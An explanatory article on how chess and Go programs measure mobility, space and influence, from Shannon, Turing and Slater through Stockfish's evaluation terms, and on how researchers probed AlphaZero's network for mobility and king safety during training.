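# Mobility, influence and keeping options open as concepts learned by game-playing agents

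## What mobility, influence and open options mean, and how to look for them in a network

In chess, Go and similar board games, a player with several good moves is usually better off than a player with one or none. Chess players talk about this as mobility and space, Go players talk about it as influence, and programmers long ago added numerical measures of these ideas to their software. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without being given any of these measures. Researchers have since looked for traces of the same ideas in the neural networks of such programs.

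The Danish Gambit, a chess opening, is a simple example of mobility. After 1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.c3 dxc3 4.Bc4 cxb2 5.Bxb2, White has five pawns against seven, and the other pieces are equal. Black, to move, has 29 legal moves, while White would have 48 if it were White's turn. White's queen alone has 14, as many as Black's queen, rooks, bishops and knights put together, and Black's light-squared bishop has none. Carl Schlechter's recommended reply, 5...d5, gives back one pawn and opens five squares to that bishop. Most theorists judge the line that follows to be about equal, so White's extra moves roughly make up for the lost pawns.

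**Mobility** is the number of choices a player has, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mobility* counts it in legal moves. Programs usually score the difference between the two sides, here 48 − 29 = 19 in White's favour. This count is crude partly because it includes bad moves. For example, White's 48 moves include taking the pawn on d7 with the queen, which loses the queen. To exclude such moves, some programs count only safe squares. The count also covers only the next move, while the chess author Dan Heisman distinguishes the moves a piece can make now from all the squares it could eventually reach.

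In 1950, Eliot Slater presented statistics showing that winners of tournament games tended to have more moves. Alan Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stands better in normal play, but said it did not follow that players should try to maximise it. He compared that inference to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that sending more shirts to the wash brings success.

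**Open options** are the distinct good continuations a player still has. Mobility is only their simplest measure, and it can be high even when a player has no good moves. When Friedrich Sämisch resigned to Aron Nimzowitsch in Copenhagen in 1923, he was ahead on material (a knight for two pawns) and had more than twenty legal moves, but by Nimzowitsch's account none of them was any use.

**Space** has two meanings in chess. *Mathematics 177 Chess*, a University of Wisconsin–Whitewater course page, measures it in the opponent's half of the board and links it to attacking chances against the king. The page uses a separate "freedom number" for flexibility, which is how easily a player can switch to a new plan. The engine terms for space that researchers later looked for in networks count the safe squares behind a player's own pawns, where pieces can regroup. From here on, "space" has this second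 meaning.

**Influence** is a concept from Go, where stones never move and legal moves are nearly always plentiful, so a player learns little from counting them. Players score **territory**, the empty points they have surrounded. Influence is the effect of stones on points that nobody has surrounded yet. The GNU Go manual's chapter *Influence Function* describes how the program computes influence, which spreads outwards from each living stone and fades exponentially. A lone stone of strength 100 contributes 33 to the next point along the line, 11 to the one after and 3 to the third. Other stones block the spread.

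### How a self-play learner trains

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's network as a function that takes a position *s* and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy head produces **p**, a probability for each move. The value head produces *v*, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The symbol θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, which start out random.

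Training is a loop. At each turn of a game the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves with a high probability and a high forecast value that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The number of visits to each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. Finally the program adjusts the weights to reduce

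$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the forecast towards the actual result, the second moves the policy towards the search's choices, and the last keeps the weights small. **π** is normally a better guide to good moves than **p** because it comes from a search that looks ahead, while **p** comes from the network alone. Each round of training therefore moves the network towards slightly stronger play, and the improved network then guides the next searches. For chess, DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps on 44 million games in nine hours. The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the open-source engine that had won the 2016 computer championship.

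At that time, Stockfish scored a position as a weighted sum of hand-written features, including material, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero received no such features, human games, opening book or endgame tables. Its loss does not reward a player for having moves to choose from. If a measure of mobility forms inside the network, it is probably because it helps predict *z* or **π**.

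The learner starts with some knowledge of the game, though. The search uses the rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's input is a stack of board-shaped grids, 119 of them for chess, which mark where each kind of piece stands now and stood over the previous seven half-moves, along with details such as castling rights. The output is also board-shaped, with 73 ways of moving a piece away from each of the 64 squares, which builds in the geometry of queen and knight moves. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. It also uses the typical number of legal moves in a game to set the scale of the random noise that makes the search explore.

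The information that a network's outputs already supply matters more for mobility than for most other concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the policy head begins to put most of its weight on legal moves while it is still training on random games. A network that has worked out its own side's legal moves has most of what it needs to count them, so finding a move count there would not be very surprising. But the mobility difference also depends on the opponent's moves, which neither the policy output nor the value output lists.

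### Probes and their controls

To look for a concept, researchers first need it as a number. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function *c* that assigns a value to a position, such as the mobility score that Stockfish computes. They feed positions through the network and record the activations **z** at some layer *l*, which in AlphaZero are 16,384 numbers. Then they fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations:

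$$g(\mathbf{z}^l) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}^l + b$$

The fitting procedure chooses **w** and *b* to bring *g* close to *c* on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. The probe's score comes from 30,000 other positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. Suppose the concept is the difference in legal moves, and its average is 0. If a probe returned 15 for the Danish Gambit position, where the true value is 19, that position would add 4² = 16 to the numerator and 19² = 361 to the denominator. If the ratio were the same over all positions, r² would be about 0.96. A probe that always returned the average would have an r² of 0.

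It is easy to read too much into a high r², because the board position completely determines mobility. A network layer can only change the form of the information in its input, so "the network contains mobility" has to mean that a simple probe can extract mobility more easily from the activations than from the board.

One control is to fit the same probe to the raw input. A weighted sum of piece placements captures part of mobility, since queens have more moves than knights, but it cannot account for a pawn blocking a rook. Any accuracy the probe gains at a later layer then comes from the network's computation. A second control gives each position a random number as its target. If the probe could predict those numbers on new positions, the set-up would have a flaw. A third control is to probe a network with untrained, random weights, which already mixes the input into thousands of new combinations,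 some of them useful by chance. McGrath and colleagues probed saved versions of AlphaZero from throughout its training, and Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, included an untrained copy of Stockfish's newer neural network.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because a weak probe may miss a concept that the network represents. A more powerful probe carries a different risk, since it may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. McGrath and colleagues deliberately chose weak probes. They point out that the penalty on the probe's weights lowers scores for concepts that the network represents square by square, because it limits how many squares the probe can read. Mobility is a sum over the whole board, so its r² could easily be too low.

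### Surrogate models and interventions

A probe shows nothing about what the network does with the information. A surrogate model gets a little closer, because it starts from the network's output. McGrath and colleagues took six Stockfish scores for each position (material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space), put them on a common scale, and fitted weights so that

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c} + b)$$

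came as close as possible to AlphaZero's own value *v*. The function tanh just keeps the result between −1 and 1. A large weight on mobility means that AlphaZero's forecast rises with mobility when the other five scores stay fixed. This is still correlation. If the network responded to well-developed pieces and had no measure of mobility at all, the surrogate would probably give mobility a good weight anyway, because developed pieces have more moves. Turing's shirts come back here in a new form.

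Only an intervention can settle whether the network uses a concept. An experimenter changes something and checks whether the network's output or play changes with it. The change can be made in three places, and mobility is hard to test in all three.

Researchers can edit the position, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, where moving the queen out of danger leaves the king in check. Mobility is even harder to isolate, because taking away a bishop's moves requires moving the bishop or blocking its path, and either change also alters threats and king safety.

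Researchers can also alter the activations from which a probe reads the concept, then run the later layers on the result. This tests directly whether the network uses the information. But the altered activations may be unlike any that arise in real play. The output may then be nonsense, and a drop in playing strength would be little evidence that the network uses the concept.

Experimenters can also change the training data. Pálsson and Björnsson deleted every position in which, for instance, only one side had both its bishops, trained a new network on the rest, and played it against the regular one for 9,000 games. The difference in Elo rating (a scale of playing strength on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%) measures how much the concept contributed to playing strength. For comparison, they did the same with a feature they expected to be useless, the presence of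 exactly five pawns on dark squares. The method suits features that most positions lack, and no deletion removed as much as 14% of the data. Every position has some mobility, however, so an experimenter could at most remove positions where one side has much more mobility than the other, which would also remove many positions that are one-sided in other ways.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

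"The network has learned mobility" can mean any of three things:

- **Information:** a simple reader can get the concept out of the network's activations.
- **Use:** the network's moves or forecasts depend on that information.
- **A general notion:** the network has some internal measure of open options that goes beyond the features of one game.

Probes can show that a network contains information about a concept, provided they score clearly better on new positions than probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. This test is fairly easy to pass for mobility, because the policy head has to compute a lot about legal moves anyway.

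Showing that a network uses a concept such as mobility requires an intervention that changes the network's output in the predicted direction. Lowering the internal measure of White's mobility should lower the forecast for White, and by more than an equally large change to something irrelevant would. A surrogate model's weights make the claim more plausible but don't prove it. Plain probe scores are even weaker evidence, since Pálsson and Björnsson found concepts with nearly identical scores that differed clearly in their worth to the player.

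A general notion is much harder to show, and testing a network on a second game may not settle the question. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero's design learned three games but that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. That failure is weak evidence either way, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a Go position (17 grids of 19 by 19 points) does not fit the input of a chess network (119 grids of 8 by 8). If separate networks for chess, Othello and Hex each developed a move count, that would show only that counting moves helps in each of those games.

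A single network that plays several games, or one game under altered rules, could provide better evidence if, in every game or rule set, the same internal quantity tracked a player's options and intervening on it changed play. Within one game, positions like Sämisch's are informative because the player has many legal moves but few good ones. An internal measure of options should be low there, while a count of legal moves would stay above twenty.

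## Mobility and king safety as chess programmers wrote them

Before anyone looked for mobility, king safety or space in a neural network, programmers had turned all three into formulas. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave this example of an evaluation function:

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

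Each Δ is White's number minus Black's, and *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and *M* is the number of legal moves. Each extra move adds 0.1, so ten are worth one pawn. In the Danish Gambit position, White is two pawns down but has 19 more moves than Black and an isolated pawn on a2, so the formula gives −2 + 1.9 − 0.5 = −0.6.

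Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions, because a material count halfway through an exchange of queens is meaningless. His appendix lists features under "commitments, attacks and options", such as pieces that cannot move freely because they are guarding something, and attacks that let a player choose whether to exchange. These features are closer to the idea of keeping options open than a move count is, but Shannon gave no formula for them.

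Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote their own rules in 1948. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) sets them out in full. Each queen, rook, bishop and knight scores the square root of its number of moves, with a capture counting as two moves. The square root makes a piece's first few moves the most valuable. When Turing played 4.Nf3 in a game he worked out on paper, his queen dropped from six moves to three (−0.7), the knight went from three to five (+0.5), and the rook in the corner from none to one (+1.0).

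Turing's king-safety rule counts a queen's mobility as a penalty. The player imagines a queen on the king's square and subtracts the square root of the number of moves it could make, since an enemy piece could attack the king along the same lines. On the first move, pushing the king's pawn two squares gives the imaginary queen two moves, instead of the one it would have if the pawn moved one square. A program that follows the rules exactly therefore prefers 1.e3 to 1.e4, though Turing himself played 1.e4.

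### Slater's statistics

Neither formula was based on data. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, took 78 master games that one side had won by move 40 and counted both players' legal moves. The counts rose as the players developed their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The winners had more legal moves than the losers throughout, and the difference grew.

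Slater then took 380 games in which neither player had won material by move 20, so the result cannot simply reflect extra pieces. He compared White's wins minus losses, as a share of all games, with the mobility advantage *M* at that point, scaled to run from −1 to +1. The points lay close to a straight line:

$$f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M$$

This makes it possible to check Shannon's guess that ten moves are worth a pawn. An extra pawn at move 20 changed *f* by +0.27 when White had it and by −0.21 when Black had it, an average size of about 0.24. The same change in *f* requires *M* to change by 0.24 / 1.658 ≈ 0.145. If *M* is the difference in moves divided by the two sides' total, and each side has about 30 moves, a pawn is worth roughly nine moves.

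Mobility was much less useful for predicting single games. Guessing at random among win, draw and loss gave an error of 89 points per hundred games. Ranking the games by mobility reduced the error to 63, and ranking them by mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Slater also found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and space, which he defined as the squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny to the opponent.

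In *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, Slater replied to MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing. He answered Turing's comparison with the laundry of successful men by saying that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage. This is only weak evidence against Turing's view, because a good plan could produce more available moves first and other advantages later. Stumpers objected that leading players of the 1920s had already moved away from mobility. In Alekhine's Defence, for example, Black moves a knight around the board without gaining mobility.

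A later article, *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, reports that several definitions of mobility correlate strongly with good positions and eventual wins, but it disputes that mobility is fundamentally important. The correlation therefore seems solid, and the disagreement is about what causes it.

### Stockfish's mobility term

Stockfish's programmers kept a hand-written evaluation until June 2023, when, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 16 dropped it and relied on neural networks. The source code of Stockfish 12 (2020), which the Linux distribution Debian publishes, contains a late version. It scores mobility in four steps:

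1. For each knight, bishop, rook and queen, the program finds the squares the piece attacks. Bishops see through queens, and rooks see through queens and friendly rooks. A pinned piece keeps only the squares along the line of the pin.
2. It removes squares that enemy pawns attack. It also removes the squares of the side's own king and queen, of pieces shielding the king, and of the side's own pawns if they are blocked or still on their first two ranks.
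3. It counts the remaining squares and looks up a bonus for that type of piece.
4. It adds up the bonuses and subtracts Black's total from White's.

Each bonus has a middlegame and an endgame value, and the program blends the two according to how much material is left. The table lists some of these values, middlegame first. On the same scale, a pawn is worth about 125 in the middlegame and about 200 in the endgame.

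| Piece | No squares | 2 squares | 4 squares | 8 squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | −62 / −81 | −12 / −31 | 3 / 5 | 33 / 25 | 33 / 25 (8 squares) |
| Bishop | −48 / −59 | 16 / −3 | 38 / 24 | 63 / 65 | 98 / 97 (13 squares) |
| Rook | −60 / −78 | 2 / 23 | 3 / 70 | 40 / 134 | 62 / 172 (14 squares) |
| Queen | −30 / −48 | −8 / −7 | 20 / 40 | 38 / 78 | 116 / 219 (27 squares) |

As in Turing's rule, the first squares a piece can move to add the most to its score. A knight gains 50 middlegame units by going from no squares to two, but only 11 by going from six to eight. Rooks gain far more from mobility in the endgame, when the files are open, than in the middlegame.

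For the Danish Gambit position, the middlegame bonuses come out as follows:

| Piece | White's squares | White's bonus | Black's squares | Black's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 14 | +67 | 5 | +23 |
| Light-squared bishop | 7 | +63 | 0 | −48 |
| Dark-squared bishop | 7 | +63 | 5 | +51 |
| Two rooks | 1 each | −40 | 1 each | −40 |
| King's knight | 3 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Queen's knight | 3 | −4 | 2 | −12 |
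| **Total** | | **+145** | | **−30** |

All the pieces are still on the board, so only the middlegame values count. By those values, White's advantage is 175 units, or about 1.4 pawns, compared with 1.9 by Shannon's formula.

The squares that Stockfish counts differ from a piece's legal moves. None of the four rooks can move, but Stockfish counts one square for each because it protects the knight beside it. White's queen has 14 counted squares and 14 legal moves, but the count leaves out d6, which Black's c-pawn guards, and includes b1, where the queen protects a knight. "Safe mobility" has a fairly loose meaning in this program because only enemy pawns make a square unsafe. The count therefore includes d7, where the queen can capture but would then be lost.

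### King safety and space

Stockfish's king-safety term starts with the pawns sheltering the king and then adds up danger points. Some of the larger items are:

- a check that the enemy can give safely on the next move: 645 points for a bishop, 772 for a queen, 792 for a knight and 1,084 for a rook, and more if there are several
- each weakly defended square around the king: 185 points
- the number of enemy pieces attacking the area around the king, multiplied by the sum of their weights
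- the enemy having no queen: −873 points

In the Danish Gambit position, White's two bishops (weight 52 each) and queen (weight 10) all reach squares near Black's king. Multiplying the number of attacking pieces (3) by their total weight (114) gives 342 danger points.

The program also adds the enemy's lead in middlegame mobility to the danger total, which adds 175 points to the danger for Black's king. If the total is above 100, the program squares it, divides by 4,096, and subtracts the result from the middlegame score of the side whose king is in danger. Raising the danger from 1,000 to 1,175 raises the penalty from 244 units to 337. The same mobility lead adds much less to the penalty when the king is otherwise safe.

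Because of this overlap, king safety and mobility are not independent concepts in this version of Stockfish. A network that represented only mobility would predict part of the king-safety score. The threats term also overlaps with mobility, since it includes a bonus of 7 units for each square where a side restricts the movement of enemy pieces.

The space term covers only the c, d, e and f files, on the second, third and fourth ranks from the player's side. It counts squares that hold none of the player's own pawns and that no enemy pawn attacks. A square up to three steps behind a friendly pawn counts twice if no enemy piece attacks it either. The program then computes

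$$\text{space} = \frac{\text{count} \times w^2}{16}$$

where *w* is the number of the player's own pieces and pawns, minus 3, plus the number of blocked pawns (up to nine). The more crowded the board, the more a free square is worth. The term applies only to the middlegame, and it disappears once the players have exchanged, for example, both queens.

In the Danish Gambit, White has a count of 12 and *w* = 10, which gives 75 units. Black has a count of 7 and *w* = 12, which gives 63. White leads by only 12 units in space, compared with 175 in mobility, partly because Black's two extra pawns increase *w*. Slater's correlation of 0.83 used a different definition of space, so we can infer little from it about how closely these two Stockfish terms agree.

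### How much mobility the piece values already contain

A material count also measures mobility to some extent, because more valuable pieces generally have more moves. Averaging each piece's moves over every square of an empty board shows this. The Chess Variant Pages' *Footnote* on average mobility traces the method to a 19th-century book. A knight has 84 moves in total from the 16 squares in one quarter of the board, an average of 5.25. A bishop has 7 moves from each of the 28 edge squares, 9 from each of the 20 squares in the next ring, 11 from each of the 12 in the ring after that, and 13 from each of the 4 central squares, so its average is 560 / 64 = 8.75. A rook always has 14 moves, and a queen combines the rook's moves and the bishop's.

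| Piece | Average moves | Scaled so that a rook is 5 | Usual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5.25 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Rook | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Queen | 22.75 | 8.1 | 9 |

The bishop fits well and the queen fairly well. The method values the knight much too low, probably because the knight jumps over other pieces and so loses less mobility on a crowded board. At the start of a game the knights can move while the bishops, rooks and queen cannot. The method also fails for pawns, whose value comes largely from the chance of promotion, and for the king, which averages about 6.6 moves but whose loss ends the game.

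Programmers have to avoid counting the same advantage twice. According to a post quoted by op12no2 in *Most common/top evaluation features?*, the engine Fruit gave 4 points per move to knights and bishops, 2 to rooks and 1 to queens. Multiplying these weights by each piece's average number of moves on an empty board gives 21 points for a knight, 35 for a bishop, 28 for a rook and about 23 for a queen. The weights cancel most of the difference between types of piece, so the score mainly measures how free a piece is for its type. According to the post, the queen's weight is also low because many of its moves go to squares that an enemy rook or minor piece guards, where it would be lost.

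For anyone probing a network, a raw count of moves is thus a poor target, because part of it is just material.

### What a mobility term is worth in Elo

Programmers can measure a term's worth by removing it and playing the two versions against each other. Piotr Cichy did this for the engine nanoSzachy and posted the results in a forum thread with Muller, Georgiev and Corbit, *Most important eval elements*. Each match had 1,000 to 3,000 fast games. Mobility was worth 130 Elo, so the version with it would be expected to score about 68%. Passed pawns were worth 60 Elo, the pawn shield around the king 21, and the king-safety term, which was very simple, 3. Cichy called the figures estimates, and a few thousand games cannot distinguish 3 Elo from zero.

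Other figures are similar or lower. In *What's mobility worth in your engine?*, a thread with Peters, Erik Madsen reports that adding piece mobility to MadChess gained 62 Elo against ten other engines. Kulju, in *Most Important Evaluation Terms*, puts the gain at 100 Elo or more with a good lookup table. King (1997), in *Mobility in evaluation functions*, recalls reading an estimate by Schaeffer that a mobility term was worth about one ply (half-move) of extra search.

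Adjusting an existing table has a much smaller effect. When a Stockfish developer retuned the mobility bonuses in December 2015, the new version won 9,367 of 49,402 games and lost 9,037 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20151222-1002*, 2015), a gain of about 2 Elo.

All these numbers depend on what else the evaluation contains. Several programmers in the thread with Muller and colleagues pointed out that evaluation terms overlap, so removing one weakens play less when others can partly replace it. For example, a table of bonuses for placing each piece on good squares tends to put pieces where they have many moves.

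One participant in that thread recalled that at a tournament, probably in Paderborn in 1995, the commentator David Levy suggested that the engine Ferret was trying to make its rooks more mobile. Ferret's programmer, Bruce Moreland, replied that it had no concept of mobility. Its moves only made it look as though it had one, and an observer could make the same mistake about a neural network.

### Samuel's checkers program

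In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that set its own evaluation weights by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, kept changing its evaluation while the other, Beta, left its own fixed. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the second score was higher, terms that had counted in the position's favour tended to gain weight. When Alpha had won a majority of games, Beta adopted its evaluation. AlphaZero's training also uses search to correct an evaluation, but it adjusts a whole network.

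Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. It regularly moved the least useful one to a reserve list and tried another. Three of Samuel's definitions concern mobility:

- **MOB** counts the squares a side can move to.
- **DENY** counts those where the opponent could capture the piece without losing one in return.
- **MOBIL** is MOB minus DENY, a count of safe squares much like the ones chess programmers used later.

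Other terms combined two features, and depended on whether each was above or below a threshold.

After 42 games, six of the 12 leading terms combined a mobility measure with something else. The one with the largest weight paired MOBIL with control of the centre. The program had discarded MOBIL as a separate term after adjusting it 707 times, most likely because the combined terms already carried most of the same information. Samuel warned that the series was too short to show that the program would reach the best choice of terms.

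Mobility is more directly linked to winning in checkers than in chess, because a checkers player who cannot move loses. Samuel had the program test for this condition separately. He had tried scoring positions without the usual checkers concepts, but none of those schemes worked. He also found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own terms, so it could only choose and weight the versions of mobility he had defined.

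## AlphaZero: probing a chess network for mobility and king safety

Samuel's checkers program could only select from measures of mobility that Samuel had defined. AlphaZero started with no such measures, so any it has must have formed during training. In November 2021, McGrath and colleagues released the preprint that set the pattern for testing this in game-playing networks, and a revised version appeared in *PNAS* a year later. Most of the team worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, but it also included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, who studied AlphaZero's games for signs of what it had learned.

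### The network, the concepts and the positions

The team trained AlphaZero for a million steps, somewhat longer than DeepMind's original run. Each step adjusted the network's weights using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games, and after every 1,000 steps, the newest network was used to generate the next games.

The network passes each position through 20 blocks. If $\mathbf{z}^l$ is the set of activations after block *l*, the next block computes

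$$\mathbf{z}^{l+1} = \mathbf{z}^l + f_l(\mathbf{z}^l)$$

Each block adds to the activations it receives, so information from one block stays available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it. The policy and value heads read only the activations after block 20. If a probe can read a concept after block 5 but not after block 20, neither head is likely to use it directly.

The team used as concepts the terms of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, an earlier version of the hand-written code described above, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen or has a pawn pinned to the king. For mobility and king safety, it used Stockfish's scores, which compare the two sides. The team chose Stockfish 8 so that readers could relate the results to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about AlphaZero's chess by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

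The positions came from 100,000 human games in the archive of the chess publisher ChessBase. After removing duplicates, the team drew 160,000 positions, including 30,000 used only to set the strength of the penalty on the probes' weights. Positions a few moves apart in one game have similar mobility, so a probe could look better than it is if it was fitted and scored on positions from the same game. This effect is probably small, because the team drew fewer than two positions per game on average.

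The team fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, block and saved version of the network. Plotting the scores by depth and training time shows where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable. The plots also include two of the controls described earlier, the raw input (depth 0) and the untrained network (step 0). Probes trained on random numbers scored zero everywhere.

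### When mobility becomes readable

McGrath and colleagues show the r² for mobility and king safety only in plots, not as numbers. They report that for many of the concepts, accuracy is low for the raw input and the untrained network, and stays low at every depth until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the training run. After that, it rises quickly with depth over the first blocks and levels off, usually by the tenth. They also report that the r² for mobility, king safety and threats rises sharply at around 32,000 steps.

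The control on the raw input rules out the possibility that mobility is readable only because players with more pieces have more moves. The network's input has a separate grid for each type of piece, so a probe can work out the material balance exactly by adding up grids. If material were the only reason mobility was readable, the probe would do as well on the input as on the later blocks.

The levelling-off suggests that the network does most of the relevant computation in its first half. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks either choose moves or compute features that the tested concepts don't cover.

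Even in the fully trained network, the probes predict many concepts accurately but not perfectly. The penalty on the probe's weights may explain part of the shortfall. The network may also have its own measure that differs from Stockfish's. The team found signs of this in the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a score much better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

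The team attributes this to a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function can ignore captures that are about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and when it does, its network has to account for the remaining captures.

The same could apply to mobility. Stockfish gives a queen full credit for its open lines even if the opponent is about to capture it. A network that gave such a queen no credit would have a better measure of a player's options but a lower r² against Stockfish's score. The threats score may be an example of this divergence, because it first became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as AlphaZero improved, and then harder.

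### Predicting AlphaZero's forecast from six concepts

A network may contain information that doesn't affect its forecast, so the team also fitted the surrogate model $\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c} + b)$ to the value head. Here **c** holds Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Imbalance is Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. The team divided each score by its standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies between positions. It then chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between $\hat{v}$ and AlphaZero's forecast over 100,000 positions.

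Suppose the weight on material were 1 and the weight on mobility 0.2. With everything else equal, a mobility lead of one standard deviation would raise the forecast from 0 to tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20, which is an expected score of about 60%. If the player were two standard deviations ahead in material, the same mobility lead would raise the forecast only from 0.964 to 0.976. Under this formula, mobility matters most in close positions, which fits how chess players think about it.

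Because of the scaling, a weight measures the effect of a typical difference in a concept, and human games determine what counts as typical. If players in those games rarely get far ahead in mobility, the weight on mobility could be small even if AlphaZero responded strongly to each extra square.

The team first tested the method on a question with a well-known answer, how much each chess piece is worth. They predicted the forecast from differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using only positions where at least one of these differed. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values chess players normally give the pieces. This makes the method more credible, although piece values are an easy test because the input shows each piece directly.

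With the six scores, mobility and king safety both received clear weights in the trained network. Imbalance received a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon returned to about zero. Probes could still read imbalance from the network's early blocks, though not after the last block. The network therefore contains information about imbalance that it probably does not use to judge positions, which makes the result for mobility more interesting.

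### When material, mobility and king safety begin to matter

In the 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that material becomes influential at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Space has a weak influence that appears late. In the 2022 version, which uses three training runs and adds confidence intervals, the weights for material and space are the first to differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility do so after 8,000 steps and grow substantially only from 32,000.

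The two accounts of space, which seem to conflict, could both be right if the weight on space was small but consistently above zero from early on.

A rising weight on mobility does not prove that mobility became more important relative to the other concepts. Early in training, the network cannot distinguish winning positions from losing ones, so its forecasts stay close to 0 and all six weights have to be small. As its forecasts move further from 0, all six weights can grow even if their proportions stay the same. The proportions did change in at least one respect, however. According to a ChessBase article on the study, material became less important later in training, while king safety became more important.

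The dates also vary within the study. In discussing openings, McGrath and colleagues write that AlphaZero largely learns the value of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and that its value head gradually incorporates mobility over the same period. They find it reasonable that AlphaZero would understand material before it had a basic understanding that mobility is good. But if both develop in the same window, the data are weak evidence for that order.

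The spacing of the saved networks may explain much of the disagreement. Kramnik compared versions trained for 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. If the surrogate's measurements were spaced the same way, a weight that was small at 16,000 steps and large at 32,000 could have grown at any time in between.

#### Opening moves

The network's choice of opening moves provides some evidence. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy head gives roughly equal probability to all 20 of White's first moves. Then the probabilities of 1.e4 and 1.d4 rise quickly. Black's replies to 1.e4 follow a similar pattern, with 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6 together rising from 20% of the probability to 80% by about 60,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise good openings once it has the right concepts, and name material and mobility as the most relevant.

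Counting moves gives this idea mixed support. If White could move again immediately, it would have 30 legal moves after 1.e4 and 28 after 1.d4, but only 22 after 1.c4 or 1.Nf3. The two moves AlphaZero adopted first are good for mobility. However, 1.e3 also gives White 30 moves, and it did not become popular.

The second move is a clearer counterexample. After 1.e4 e5, the network at first rated both 2.d4, which leads to the Danish Gambit, and 2.Nf3 as reasonable, but it soon dropped 2.d4. Yet 2.d4 would leave White with 38 legal moves on the next turn, against 27 after 2.Nf3. If mobility influenced these preferences, other considerations clearly outweighed it here, probably including that Black can take the pawn on d4 and then attack White's queen with a knight when it recaptures.

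#### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik read games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The team generated 100 games for each pairing:

- **16,000 against 32,000 steps:** The later version won every game. Kramnik thought the earlier one had only a crude grasp of material and misjudged exchanges.
- **32,000 against 64,000 steps:** The later version won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo. Kramnik saw the main difference in king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.
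- **64,000 against 128,000 steps:** The published result is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the later version, which adds up to only 80 games. Kramnik again pointed to king safety, because the later version was better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material.

This is useful evidence that AlphaZero learned a concept of king safety, because it comes from play and does not depend on Stockfish's definition. But it is one expert's judgement, and Kramnik also considered the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every respect. A program that calculates tactics more accurately will defend its king better even if it has no separate concept of king safety.

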